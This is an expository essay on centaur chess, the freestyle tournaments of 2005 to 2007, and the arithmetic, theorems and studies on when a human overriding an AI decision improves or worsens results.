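# Centaur chess and the value of human override as AI improves

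## What centaur chess was and what people concluded from it

In centaur chess, one or more people play as a team with one or more engines, which are programs that choose or evaluate chess moves, and a person makes the final choice of move. The whole team is called a centaur. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, brought the practice to public notice in 1998 under the name "advanced chess". From 2005 to about 2014, centaurs beat engines playing alone, and writers on technology and work took this as a sign that people would keep adding value beside machines stronger than themselves. The advantage then shrank until it no longer appeared in results. People now cite both the early advantage and its decline when arguing about how long it makes sense to let a person overrule an AI system.

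The name "centaur" may be newer than the practice, and its origin is harder to trace. O'Toole (2026), in *centaur / reverse centaur*, found chess players using the word in an online discussion from December 2001, as if others already knew it. A correspondent on the same mailing list could neither confirm nor refute the common story that Kasparov coined it.

### Engines and ratings

A chess engine tries the possible moves from the current position, the replies to each, the answers to those replies, and so on. It scores the position at the end of each line by adding up values for the pieces and for features of their placement, then picks the move that leads to the best score the opponent cannot prevent. IBM's Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions a second this way. No engine can search to the end of the game, because there are about 10^120 possible games, as Kasparov noted in *The Chess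 Master and the Computer* (2010). The scores therefore don't account for threats that lie beyond the point where the search stops. Newer engines score positions with a neural network, but their search still follows a scheme that programmers wrote in the 1950s, according to the personal blog Intermittent Conjecture.

Players compare strength by Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo. A rating converts past results into a number from which one can predict future results. The standard formula, which the Irish Chess Union sets out in ICU's *Basic Rating Formulae*, gives a player's expected score in one game as

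E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the player's rating minus the opponent's, a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. After an event the new rating is the old one plus K × (actual score − expected score), where K limits how far one game can move it.

The world federation's regulations describe the rating scale as arbitrary and set its class interval at 200 points (FIDE, 2023). Only differences between ratings are therefore meaningful, and only among players whose results connect them. In February 2026 the fifth engine on the *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* was rated about 3,722, some 900 points above Kasparov in 1998, but its rating came from games against other engines. Hardware also affects results, and the engine lists that Banks (2026) announced in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*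 adjust for it by referring all results to one fixed processor. When a team with several computers beats an engine running on one, the win therefore shows less about the team's human member than the score suggests.

### From Deep Blue to León

Chess computers went from weak to strong during Kasparov's career. In 1985 he played 32 of them at once in Hamburg and won every game. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, recount how he easily beat Deep Blue's forerunner, Deep Thought, over two games in 1989 and then played Deep Blue over six games in Philadelphia in February 1996. He won that match narrowly. IBM doubled the machine's processing power, and he lost the rematch in 1997. IBM then closed the project, so there was no third match. Kasparov concluded that people and computers have opposite strengths and weaknesses, and he proposed that they play as partners.

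Kasparov tried centaur chess against Veselin Topalov of Bulgaria in León, Spain, from 9 to 13 June 1998. *The Week in Chess 188* (Crowther, 1998) reports that both players had identical PCs with the engine Fritz 5 and a database of past games. Each had one hour for all his moves, so they had to ration their consultations. Kasparov ran short of time in the first game, probably from overusing the PC. On the second day he waited several minutes for the engine to analyse a line, realised that it would never resolve the position, and played a move on intuition. In the fifth game he kept consulting the engine late in the game, when Crowther thought he should have played the position himself. He lost, and would probably have drawn otherwise.

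The match finished 3–3, and Kasparov won a blitz play-off. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers, and he concluded from the tie that the machine had nullified his advantage in calculating tactics. He may have been right, but six games are too few to show it. Kasparov was rated 2825 and Topalov 2740, which gives Kasparov an expected 0.62 points a game, or 3.7 out of six. He scored 3, and chance alone can easily move a six-game score by a point. The 4–0 was the more surprising of the two results. The León match also could not show whether a person adds anything to an engine, since both sides had one. Hartston (1998) called the match "rather pointless" in his newspaper column, *Chess*.

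The next year's match in León raised a different possibility, that handling an engine is a talent separate from playing chess. Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 on identical hardware, and Speelman (1999), in *Chess*, put this down partly to Anand's ease with the computer. Speelman had never seen anyone else operate the database program nearly as fast, while Karpov reportedly preferred to study opponents' games from print-outs. Anand was also the stronger player by then, and the two had picked different engines, so nobody can say how much of the margin came from operating skill. Still, the idea that this skill is a separate talent became the centre of Kasparov's later argument.

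### The lesson people drew

Kasparov made that argument in 2010, when he wrote about a 2005 online tournament. Two American amateurs with three computers had won it ahead of grandmasters. He concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong computer alone and, "more remarkably", a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. He was referring to the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look very deeply into positions.

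The formula contains two separate comparisons. A team beats an engine alone only as long as the engine still makes mistakes that a person can find. But a well-run team will beat a badly run one even if engines become so good that every human change makes the play worse. A weak player who leaves the engine alone will then still beat a grandmaster who keeps interfering. The better process in that case is to do nothing, so the second comparison can stay true long after the person has stopped contributing.

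In Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity (Ep. 22)* (2017), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Kasparov whether a person with a set of programs was still better than the single strongest program. "There's no doubt about it," Kasparov answered, adding that it depended on the operator and that he was not a very good one himself. In *Adding Humanity to Smart Machines*, an interview with Mols about his 2017 book, Kasparov was sure that the same was true in all fields of human-machine cooperation. He gave the example of machine translation, where the last few per cent of accuracy are the hardest to achieve and people can make the difference, but he cited no measurement from outside chess.

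By then Cowen had applied the idea to economics. In *Average Is Over* (2013), he argues that a worker's wages will depend on whether their skills complement the machine's. He uses chess to support the argument, and Publishers Weekly's reviewer complained of "chapter after chapter" on the subject. In an interview reproduced by Farnam Street, Cowen offered the human-computer team as a metaphor for much of the future job market. He said very strong players make poor partners because they are too tempted to substitute their own judgement. The best operators run two or three engines, check where they disagree, and probe there. In the book, Cowen says he would trust himself over the engine Shredder in complex strategic positions, in some endgames, when the program plays dubious openings, and when it grabs material too readily, but would otherwise defer to it.

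Cowen did not promise in the book that this would last. The American Interest (2013) lists the stages that he expected other industries to go through, following chess. At first, people are the experts and improve the program. Later they only correct its obvious miscalculations, and then the machine becomes the expert and the human adds little. Finally, computers take over the middle-wage jobs, and only people who can still add value stay.

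In November 2013 Cowen suggested on his blog that chess might be close to that point. Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) lists four ways in which a person can improve on an engine:

- steering the search away from useless variations;
- spotting where different engines disagree and making them look harder there;
- managing the clock;
- preparing a trap in the opponent's stored opening moves.

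Better engines make most of these harder to exploit. Cowen thought that comparing engines might last longest, but the person has to look deeper to find a serious disagreement and then has more trouble telling which engine to trust. Commentators on a computer-chess forum thought that people still helped when they had a day for each move, but perhaps no longer at ninety minutes a game. Cowen then imagined someone who reads medical scans alongside a computer. This person adds real value for thirteen years, needing more time each year to improve on the machine, and then one day adds nothing, which economists call zero marginal product.

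Five years later, Cowen concluded in Marginal Revolution's *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018) that the age was "surely" over, for now. He was responding to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program whose results had stunned the chess world. He thought it possible that people would be useful again once several programs of that class existed, because the programs would sometimes disagree and a person could help judge between them. He did not explain why another program could not do the judging.

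### The opposite reading

The harshest verdict came the same month from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, in a Reddit comment that avturchin (2018) reposted in *Gwern about centaurs*. Gwern called it very irresponsible to have fostered complacency with the centaur idea. He argued that engines were always going to keep improving and that the human partner would at some point become a net liability. He estimated that the centaur era in chess lasted barely a decade, and that it would have been shorter if serious research on computer chess had continued after Deep Blue or if the tournaments had kept running to record the change. For the board game Go, his estimate was a year at best. The repost's headline, that no human-machine combination stays useful for more than ten years, is avturchin's paraphrase and overstates Gwern's claim.

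This charge is partly unfair to Cowen's book, because Cowen had published the warning himself. It fits the popular version better. Farnam Street's first takeaway from the book is that human-computer teams are the best teams, with no time limit given, and Kasparov still had "no doubt" about this in 2017. Gwern and Cowen agreed about chess itself by the end of 2018.

These conclusions may not apply beyond chess. A reader called norswap, commenting on the repost, objected that one cannot easily generalise from games with limited options and full information to the whole range of human work. New Savanna (2022), a blog, similarly objects to Cowen that most tasks are ill-defined, unlike chess. Kasparov had accepted part of this point in 2010, writing that chess is directly susceptible to computing power because both players can see everything, whereas poker has hidden cards. Even with hidden information,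 though, a human partner may not help. Cowen's 2013 post links to a source claiming that human-computer teams do not beat the machine at poker either.

Gwern answered norswap about three years later. In that case, he wrote, Cowen and Kasparov should not have told people to generalise from such games when they liked the result. The reply shows that the optimists were inconsistent, but it doesn't answer the objection. If chess is too closed a game to teach us anything about radiology, we can't learn anything about radiology from either the rise or the decline of centaurs. Gwern can fairly insist, though, that nobody cite the victories of 2005 as a precedent while dismissing what happened next.

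### Five terms and three questions

Part of the quarrel comes from people using "better" for different comparisons, and a few terms help to keep them apart.

A person *overrides* a machine when they replace its choice with another, as when a driver ignores the navigation app and turns down a side street. If the app's route was right and the side street is a dead end, the driver has made a *false override*.

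*Augmentation* means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. A tourist who knows little Portuguese can read a menu far better with a translation app, even if the app would do just as well without him. *Synergy* means that the person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. A woman translating her grandmother's letters with an app may achieve this if the app supplies the grammar and she explains family nicknames it wouldn't recognize.

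An *adaptive reserve* is a group of people kept available to handle cases that the machine was not built or trained for. One example is the attendant at a row of self-service tills, who does little on most days but is needed when a customer brings a voucher from a shop that the chain bought last week. Kasparov made a similar point when Cowen suggested that a supermarket could run with no staff. He said that some people would have to stay because of customers' frustration and "certain accidents".

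With these terms in hand, the claims about centaurs sort into answers to three questions.

From the start, chess players did better with an engine than without one. Crowther observed at León that even brief use of an engine removes the crudest tactical blunders. This remains true however much engines improve, since a beginner who copies a perfect engine plays perfectly. The improvement is therefore poor evidence that the beginner is needed.

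Kasparov's claim about the strong computer, Cowen's turning point and Gwern's "liability" all concern whether a person and a machine together play better than the machine alone. The answer can change from yes to no even if nothing about the person changes.

A human reviewer may help in rare cases that averages hide. She might check 10,000 of a machine's decisions, spoil ten that were right, and catch one that would have killed somebody. Counting only correct decisions, she leaves the system nine worse off. Whether to keep her depends on how much harm the ten spoiled decisions do, and a trial of 300 cases would most likely include no fatal one. Chess is little help in judging this, because its rules are fixed, so an engine never faces a position from outside the game, and every loss counts the same whatever caused it.

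## When an override helps: the arithmetic, a theorem and a simulation

Cowen's turning point, when the human partner stops adding anything, follows from simple counting. Someone who checks a machine's decisions can raise the score by correcting errors and lower it by replacing right answers with wrong ones. Leaving an answer alone, or swapping one wrong answer for another, doesn't change the score.

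Let e be the machine's error rate, d the share of its errors that the person corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the person spoils. If all errors cost the same, the person's net gain per case is

gain = e·d − (1 − e)·f

and it reaches zero at

e = f / (d + f)

Suppose a person corrects half of the machine's errors (d = 0.5) and spoils one in fifty of its right answers (f = 0.02). If the machine errs in 20% of cases, 1,000 decisions contain 200 errors, and the person corrects 100 of them but spoils 16 of the 800 right answers. That is a net gain of 84 right answers, or 8.4 percentage points. At an error rate of 5%, the gain shrinks to 0.6 points. At 1%, the person corrects five of the ten errors but spoils about twenty right answers, which lowers the team's accuracy by about 1.5 points. The person's overrides help only when the machine's error rate is above about 3.8%.

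By the same formula, the person's overrides help only if d/f is greater than (1 − e)/e. When the machine errs in 20% of cases, the person must be more than 4 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. At 5% the ratio must exceed 19, and at 1% it must exceed 99. With f still at 0.02 and an error rate of 1%, even someone who caught every error would do about one percentage point worse than the machine alone, and could help only by making fewer false overrides.

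Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reach the same condition by another route. Suppose the machine is more accurate than the person, and the final decision never departs from an answer that both of them gave. They prove that the pair then achieves synergy exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. They also give counts from seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided. These are the rates that follow from the counts:

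| Task | AI's error rate | Errors corrected (d) | Right answers spoiled (f) | Break-even error rate | Gain over AI alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 20% | 66% | 20% | 23% | −3.0 |
| Heart rhythm (ECG) | 30% | 29% | 17% | 38% | −3.6 |
| Gut bleeding (endoscopy) | 17% | 49% | 16% | 25% | −5.6 |
| Bowel inflammation (endoscopy) | 19% | 39% | 10% | 20% | −0.5 |
| Ulcerative colitis (endoscopy) | 20% | 63% | 10% | 14% | +4.3 |
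| Colorectal lesions (endoscopy) | 27% | 42% | 5% | 12% | +7.3 |
| Spinal fractures (X-ray) | 22% | 86% | 11% | 11% | +10.4 |

The radiologists who read knee scans corrected two thirds of the AI's errors, a much larger share than the endoscopists who judged colorectal lesions did. But they also changed a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones, which made the results worse overall.

Campagner and colleagues attribute the four losses to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts don't fit this well, because clinicians in all four studies overrode the AI often, and their false overrides outnumbered their corrections, by 249 to 203 for the knee scans. These clinicians interfered too much, given how good the AI was. The design may have encouraged this, since they committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Five of the seven studies used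 a simulated AI, so the rates are weak evidence about any real product.

### Unequal stakes and the cost of checking

Errors rarely all cost the same. Let B be the benefit of correcting one of the machine's errors, C the cost of a false override, and r the cost of checking one case. The gain becomes

gain = e·d·B − (1 − e)·f·C − r

and the break-even error rate becomes

e = (f·C + r) / (d·B + f·C)

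Suppose a program declares bridge cables sound, and an engineer can override it by ordering a closer inspection. We leave d and f unchanged and ignore the cost of her time. If a missed crack is ten times as bad as a needless inspection, the threshold falls from 3.8% to 0.4%. At an error rate of 1%, four in five of her overrides are false alarms, but overall they still do much more good than harm. The threshold rises if a false override does more damage than a missed error, as when a surgeon operates needlessly on a patient with a minor complaint. If it does ten times as much, the threshold is about 29%.

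B has to be the value of the corrections the person actually makes. If the engineer finds hairline cracks but misses the dangerous ones, B doesn't include the value of preventing a bridge collapse.

Checking each case takes the same work however rare errors become. With d at 0.5, the engineer checks ten cables for every error she corrects when the program errs in 20% of cases, and 200 when it errs in 1%. If checking 100 cables costs as much as one error, and the stakes are otherwise equal, the threshold rises from 3.8% to 5.8%. Even for a person who never makes a false override (f = 0), the threshold is r/(d·B), or 2% in this example. Below that error rate, checking the program costs more than it saves.

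### Why the two rates move

So far d and f have stayed fixed while the machine improved, which is unrealistic. Both depend on how the person decides when to step in and on how the person's mistakes relate to the machine's.

Someone who is right 80% of the time, whether or not the machine is, and who always insists on their own answer will correct 80% of the machine's errors and spoil 20% of its right answers. They break even when the machine's error rate is 20%, the same as their own. A person who always insists can therefore help only a machine that is worse than they are. To improve on a better machine, they have to give way when they are unsure, so that f falls faster than d.

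That gets harder when the person and the machine make mistakes on the same cases. If a fracture is so faint that the program misses it, the radiologist has probably missed it too, and d drops even though no one has become less skilled. Better machines may make this worse, because the easy errors that people could catch are likely to disappear first. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions that the correlation between human and machine errors must satisfy for the two to gain from working together. Current models did not naturally meet these conditions on a range of real-world forecasting benchmarks, and prompts designed to make the models err where people don't had only a limited effect.

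*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models what happens as the AI improves and the overlap stays the same. In the model, the person and the AI each estimate an unknown quantity by averaging the clues they have, drawn from many independent ones. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person has already seen. A person who combined the two estimates perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone, however strong it became, because they could extract whatever was new in each.

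But people tend to treat an AI's agreement as independent confirmation, so they count the shared clues twice. Amin and colleagues call this correlation neglect and cite an experiment with radiologists as one example. If a person makes this mistake, a strong enough AI does better alone than the pair does. Strength here means precision, the inverse of the variance of an estimate. Suppose the person's clues are exactly as informative as what everyone knew beforehand. At an overlap of 45%, the AI alone overtakes the pair once its precision is about 1.5 times the person's. At an overlap of 10%, its precision has to be about 5.7 times the person's. Above 75%, the pair never beats both of its members, however strong the AI is.

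Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually wins if AI keeps improving and people's use of it doesn't. The second condition matters because the AI wins in their model only when people double-count information it has already used. Someone who learned to ask what the AI had already taken into account could delay the turning point. They would still need information the AI lacked, and the overlap between what they know and what the AI knows can grow if engineers give the AI new sensors or records.

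### Broken legs

The most useful clue of this kind is a fact that settles the case. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the professor has just broken his leg, he almost certainly won't go, but the formula has no variable for broken legs because they are so rare. Anyone who knows about the broken leg should therefore ignore the formula.

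A person who steps in only for broken legs will correct few of the machine's errors but spoil almost none of its correct decisions, so d/f can be large enough to improve on a very good machine. But people may see broken legs where there are none. A parole officer may feel that a prisoner's remorse makes him an exception to the statistics, even though many of the prisoners in those statistics also showed remorse.

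Meehl and other psychologists compared formulas with expert judgement for decades. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, put the number of studies at close to 140, on subjects from bankruptcy to heart attacks. Whenever both sides had the same data, the formula did better. Most of these studies compared a person with a formula, though, whereas an official who overrides a risk score has presumably still used it, as Cohen points out in *Risk Assessment Overrides*.

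A few of the early studies did test people who saw a formula's answer and could change it. In one, researchers correctly told participants that the candidate whose team finished higher had won baseball's Most Valuable Player award 70% of the time. Anyone who always followed this rule would have got 14 answers right. Participants on average got fewer, and those who knew baseball well did worse than those who didn't, apparently because they used the rule less. In another, experts received a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis in personality test results, but their judgements were less valid than the rule. Dawes and colleagues warn that researchers had studied only a few such settings.

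They also offer an explanation, which splits an expert's judgements into three parts: what a weighted sum of the available facts reproduces, a consistent remainder that presumably reflects intuition, and random noise. Only the weighted sum correlates with what later happens. An expert who departs from a good formula is therefore relying mostly on the other two parts, which don't help predict the outcome.

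Dawes looked for broken legs himself at the University of Oregon, where he wanted to reject graduate applicants automatically if their grades and test scores fell below a cut-off. He told the admissions committee that it would see only applicants who had passed, but he slipped in any below the cut-off who seemed to have a particular strength that their grades and scores didn't reflect. The committee rated none of them highly enough to have any chance of admission, because for each one somebody above the cut-off had a comparable strength. The test didn't show how the applicants he slipped in would have done as students.

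Experts won some comparisons, and in the medical ones they had information that the formula lacked. An intensive-care doctor who had examined the patients predicted outcomes better than the APACHE-II scoring system. But a later version, APACHE-III, beat such doctors at predicting who would survive to leave hospital. When a person's advantage comes from extra information, someone can often add that information to the next formula.

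Extra information doesn't guarantee an advantage either. In Pennsylvania, parole interviewers met the prisoners in person and read their files. Their ratings had a correlation of at most 0.06 with the parolees' behavior over the next year. A formula using three facts from the file also predicted poorly, with a correlation of 0.22.

Officials in the justice system also override risk scores, and their record is little better. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* looked at a score that staff in Ontario use to estimate whether an offender will reoffend. Staff overrode the score in 15.4% of cases, nearly always to raise the risk level, and the adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, by Laurier and Guay, found overrides in 32.5% of cases in a sample of 597 young offenders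 in Québec, again mostly upward and with no improvement in prediction.

An official may fear releasing a violent man far more than supervising a harmless one. That would justify lowering the threshold for everyone, but not overriding the level upward for selected people. If officials had raised the level for the people who were more dangerous, the adjusted levels would have predicted better.

Averages like these can hide large differences between people. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. The study required new statistical methods because nobody can observe how a defendant would have behaved if the judge had decided otherwise. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most chose their exceptions no better than chance. The other 10%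 outperformed it in both accuracy and fairness. A court that could identify these judges in advance might let only them override.

### A theorem about combining two opinions

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that almost every rule for settling disagreements, such as always following whichever partner is more confident, is unsafe.

Peng and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions for which each partner states the probability of a yes. Both partners are calibrated, so when one of them says 80%, the answer is yes in exactly 80% of those cases. A deterministic rule turns the two probabilities into an answer, which means the same pair always gives the same answer. The goal is accuracy, the share of right answers. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the *less* accurate partner, whatever the mix of cases.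 Synergy is a stricter requirement, because the rule must then beat the more accurate partner.

The theorem is that every reliable rule always follows the same partner. It can make an exception only when the other partner is completely certain and gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. (When the favoured partner says exactly 50%, the rule must also give one fixed answer.)

A small example, built with the method of their proof, shows how a sensible rule fails. A doctor and a program each estimate the probability that a patient is ill. There are 34 patients:

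| Patients | Truth | Doctor's estimate | Program's estimate | Answer of the more confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | healthy | 80% | 40% | ill (wrong) |
| 12 | ill | 80% | 100% | ill |
| 2 | ill | 100% | 40% | ill |
| 3 | healthy | 40% | 80% | ill (wrong) |
| 12 | ill | 100% | 80% | ill |
| 2 | ill | 40% | 100% | ill |

Both are calibrated. For instance, the doctor gives 80% to fifteen patients, and twelve of them are ill. If she works alone and answers "ill" above 50%, she makes five errors, on the three healthy patients in the first row and the two ill ones in the last. The program alone also makes five. Following the more confident partner gives six errors, one more than either makes alone. Averaging the two estimates gives the same six errors.

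The rule fails because the doctor's 80% is correct for her fifteen patients as a group but not for the three to whom the program gives 40%, all of whom are healthy. Each partner's probabilities are reliable on their own, but that isn't enough to work out the right probability when the two are combined.

Two rules would work better for these 34 patients. One is to let the doctor decide except when the program is certain, which leaves three errors. Peng and colleagues recommend this kind of arrangement, where one partner usually decides and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. It amounts to Meehl's broken leg, and it is safe because a calibrated partner who gives 100% is never wrong. A partner who gives 95% can be wrong, as can a person who merely feels certain.

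The hospital could also record the outcome each time the two disagreed. It would soon notice that patients given 80% by one and 40% by the other turn out to be healthy, and a rule based on this would make no errors. The theorem doesn't rule out this method, because it covers only rules that people choose without knowing how the partners' errors relate. It also doesn't rule out pooling opinions that are known to be independent, as in Condorcet's jury theorem, where a majority of independent jurors is right more often than any one of them. But normally nobody can guarantee that a person and an AI are independent.

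Several other situations fall outside the theorem. It concerns what a rule can guarantee across every possible mix of cases, so a rule that sometimes fails may still do well on the cases a hospital sees. If the goal is to give good probabilities, scored by squared error, a plain average never does worse than the less accurate partner. Peng and colleagues also say that the result does not obviously extend to questions with more than two possible answers, and a chess position usually offers about thirty moves. The theorem also does not cover a person who looks at the case itself as well as the two numbers, as a centaur player does. Such a person can succeed, but they must know something about when the machine goes wrong, and they may have to relearn this with each new version.

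### A simulated centaur

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, tested how hard it is to acquire that knowledge in chess. They built a team from two neural networks, neither of which could search ahead. Maia learned to imitate people from human games, and the version they used plays like a strong amateur rated about 1900. Leela learned only by playing against itself. When both proposed the same move, the team played it, and when they differed, a third program chose between the two moves. This design separates choosing between moves from finding them, whereas a human centaur player has to do both.

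In the first experiment the two networks were about equally strong. Each version of the team played 1,000 games against the engine Stockfish. Maia alone averaged 0.40 a game, Leela alone averaged 0.35, and a team that chose at random between their moves scored between the two.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then let a stronger version of Stockfish choose. The team's score rose to 0.48, so there was synergy. Giving this expert more time to search hardly helped, and the best score was 0.50. At its deepest setting, the expert would have scored 0.94 playing alone. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it was too strong to be a good judge, because it rated each move as if it would play the rest of the game, when Maia and Leela had to. For example, it might choose a brilliant sacrifice that they couldn't follow up.

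A chooser with much less information did better. Shoresh and Loewenstein trained another network to predict, from the position alone and without either move as input, whether the team would do better with Maia's move or Leela's. It learned from how games ended after each choice, and the no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out gains from this kind of joint record. This team scored 0.54. By the standard rating formula, that is about 100 points better than Maia alone against the same opponent, compared with about 70 for the best expert chooser.

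Cowen could name the kinds of position in which he would trust himself over an engine. Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for similar patterns in the trained chooser's decisions, using features such as the number of pieces left, the pawn structure and the king's freedom to move. No single feature explained much. A simple weighted sum of such features, trained to choose, picked the same partner every time. Only a complicated combination worked, and it reached only 0.47. A human player would have trouble learning it as a set of rules.

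The highest score, 0.80, came from an approximate oracle. At each disagreement it played out both moves against an exact copy of the opponent and chose the one that led to the better result, which no player could do in a real game. Part of the gap between 0.54 and 0.80 therefore reflects knowledge of how this particular opponent would reply, which even a perfect judge of chess moves would lack. Still, the oracle could play only moves that Maia or Leela had proposed, so their proposals together included enough good moves to score 0.80.

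Shoresh and Loewenstein then paired the same Maia with three increasingly strong versions of Leela, against stronger opponents. The expert and the trained chooser both still improved on Leela alone with the first version, the expert by more, but neither did with the other two. The oracle still gained considerably even with the strongest Leela, though it rarely chose Maia's move. A few of Maia's moves were still very valuable, but neither the expert nor the trained chooser could tell which ones.

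Useful human moves can therefore remain even when no one can pick them out any longer. This is likely because, as Leela improves, Maia is wrong in a growing share of their disagreements, so a chooser has to become more selective just to break even. It also has fewer good examples to learn from. Shoresh and Loewenstein think their choosers failed because good examples were scarce, and they leave open whether a better method could find the decisive moves.

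This is a reason for caution about the common practice of defending human oversight with cases where the person was right and the machine was wrong. Such cases show only that an override could have helped. To gain from them, somebody has to distinguish them at the time from cases that look the same but in which the machine is right.

The simulation involved no real people, and Maia only imitates a human player. The choosers in the simulation could only pick between two finished suggestions. Unlike the original centaurs, they couldn't steer an engine's search or consult a second engine.

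## Freestyle tournaments from 2005 to 2017

Real centaurs played against engines playing alone in freestyle chess, a form of timed online chess in which players may use any help, including letting an engine play the whole game. The main series, PAL/CSS, was named after its sponsor, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, and the German magazine *Computerschach & Spiele*. It held eight events from 2005 to 2008. The server InfinityChess then held a large tournament in 2014 and a larger one in 2017. The belief that centaurs were once better than engines rests largely on these events. They were prize tournaments, not experiments, so entrants used their own computers and opening books (stored sequences of first moves) and chose whether to play as centaurs.

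### Two amateurs with three computers

The first event opened in May 2005 with a qualifier for 48 entrants, which an unknown entry called ZackS won by a point. ZackS then scored 6.5 out of 8 in the main tournament and again finished a point ahead, although the field now included grandmasters with engines. The team was Zackary Stephen, a database administrator rated just under 1400, and Steven Cramton, a school sports coach rated just under 1700, both from New Hampshire.

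Most people had expected the winner to be Hydra, an engine that the sponsor was developing on special-purpose hardware. Two versions entered, and neither reached the quarter-finals. Hydra's team explained in ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) that the 16-processor version, entered as Zor_Champ, had played without human involvement. It scored 3.5 out of 8. A person intervened in the 32-processor version's games, and it scored 4. The team had installed that version two days before the start and had not fully tested it, so its failure is poor evidence about centaurs or engines.

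In the final, Cramton and Stephen played the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a colleague of his rated above 2600. They won 2½–1½, with one win and three draws. Many spectators suspected that a famous grandmaster was helping the winners, and some guessed Kasparov. Kasparov denied it, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005).

The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary PCs, the slowest with a 1.6 GHz processor, and relied mainly on the engines Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. For each move they picked about three candidates, from experience or because the engines agreed on them. The two then explored different lines, and when one found a strong one, they examined it together and compared the engines' evaluations. Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on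 the server, so they knew which kinds of position each program evaluated wrongly.

Their one win against Dobrov shows what this involved. He had surprised them in the first game, so in the third they switched to a line that Stephen had tested in hundreds of games between engines. They chose a more common seventh move than the one they preferred, guessing that Dobrov would answer it by habit. He played his first moves instantly, then began taking two or three minutes per move, so they concluded that his preparation had run out. On move 16 they played a pawn push that Stephen had seen in a correspondence game some months before. By then they had two minutes more than they had started with, because each move added 15 seconds, while Dobrov had about 54 of his 60 minutes left.

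Cramton and Stephen overrode the engines on move 23. Nearly all the engines recommended advancing the pawn on the edge of the board. Cramton and Stephen moved the queen first, so that Dobrov would have to misplace his own queen before he could advance in the centre, and played the pawn move one turn later. Several moves after that, Fritz still rated Dobrov's position as slightly better. By move 34, almost any engine would evaluate his position as lost.

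The override may have helped, but the two players did not check whether the engines' order of moves would also have won. Most of the advantage came from preparation before the game and from guessing what their opponent would do. They acknowledged that in other games they ran short of time in complicated positions, and that in one match they had an opponent in serious trouble, argued about how to continue, and missed the best move.

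Cramton and Stephen did not repeat this success. In the second event, Stephen let Shredder play by itself and missed the final. ZackS came seventh of ten in the final of March 2007 and 54th of 112 in the main tournament that June. The method was evidently good in 2005, since a score of 12.5 out of 15 before the knock-out rounds is hard to attribute to luck. But Kasparov's formula about weak players with a better process rests largely on this one entry, whose later results were average.

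### The PAL/CSS events to 2008

The second event, in spring 2006, had shorter games, with 45 minutes a side plus 5 seconds per move, and four of the eight finalists were pure engines. The winner, Zorchamp, is hard to classify as a centaur or an engine. Hydra had played alone under that name the year before. If it did so again, the common claim that centaurs won every one of these events is wrong.

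The evidence conflicts on whether Zorchamp played without human help. A game database lists the entry as *Zor Champ (Computer)*, but ChessBase's announcement referred to a "team" driven by Hydra. A year later, Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who reported on the series, wrote in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) that people would be watching whether an engine-only player could become champion for the first time. He evidently did not count Zorchamp as one. A person therefore probably had some part in its play, but these reports don't indicate whether that person ever overrode Hydra. No engine is known for certain to have won without human help.

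For the third event, the organisers went back to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move to give people more opportunity for analysis (Nickel 2006, *Brilliancy in computer assisted chess*). The freestyle record therefore comes partly from conditions that the organisers chose to keep people useful.

Vasik Rajlich, the programmer of the engine Rybka, won that event. Dagh Nielsen, a Danish mathematician rated 2163, won the fifth in March 2007. He played alone and described his method in Nickel's *Freestyle Chess* (2007). He ran Rybka on two computers, the faster of which Rajlich had lent him. The faster one searched for the single best move, while the slower one ranked the best two, three or four, which showed him at once whether he had any real choice. He thought it more valuable to know one engine's weaknesses well than to consult several. In one qualifying game the engines predicted a draw. Nielsen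 knew that Rybka misjudged king-and-pawn endings when they were still many moves away, so he looked for a way into one, and he won when his opponent allowed it.

Two players had qualified for that final with engines alone, and both switched to centaur play. Nickel thought they feared that human opponents would prepare against Rybka playing on its own. Finalists had time to prepare because they knew in advance whom they would play. Engines did better in the qualifying tournaments, where players learned their pairings at short notice.

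In the sixth event, in June 2007, about half of the 112 entrants let an engine play automatically. Five of the ten who qualified for the final were engine-only players, so playing as a centaur gave no visible advantage in qualifying. An engine-only entry called Mission Control came first with 6.5 out of 8 and no losses, running Rybka on 32 processors when a strong rival might have four or eight. About 20 titled players took part, and none of the grandmasters qualified.

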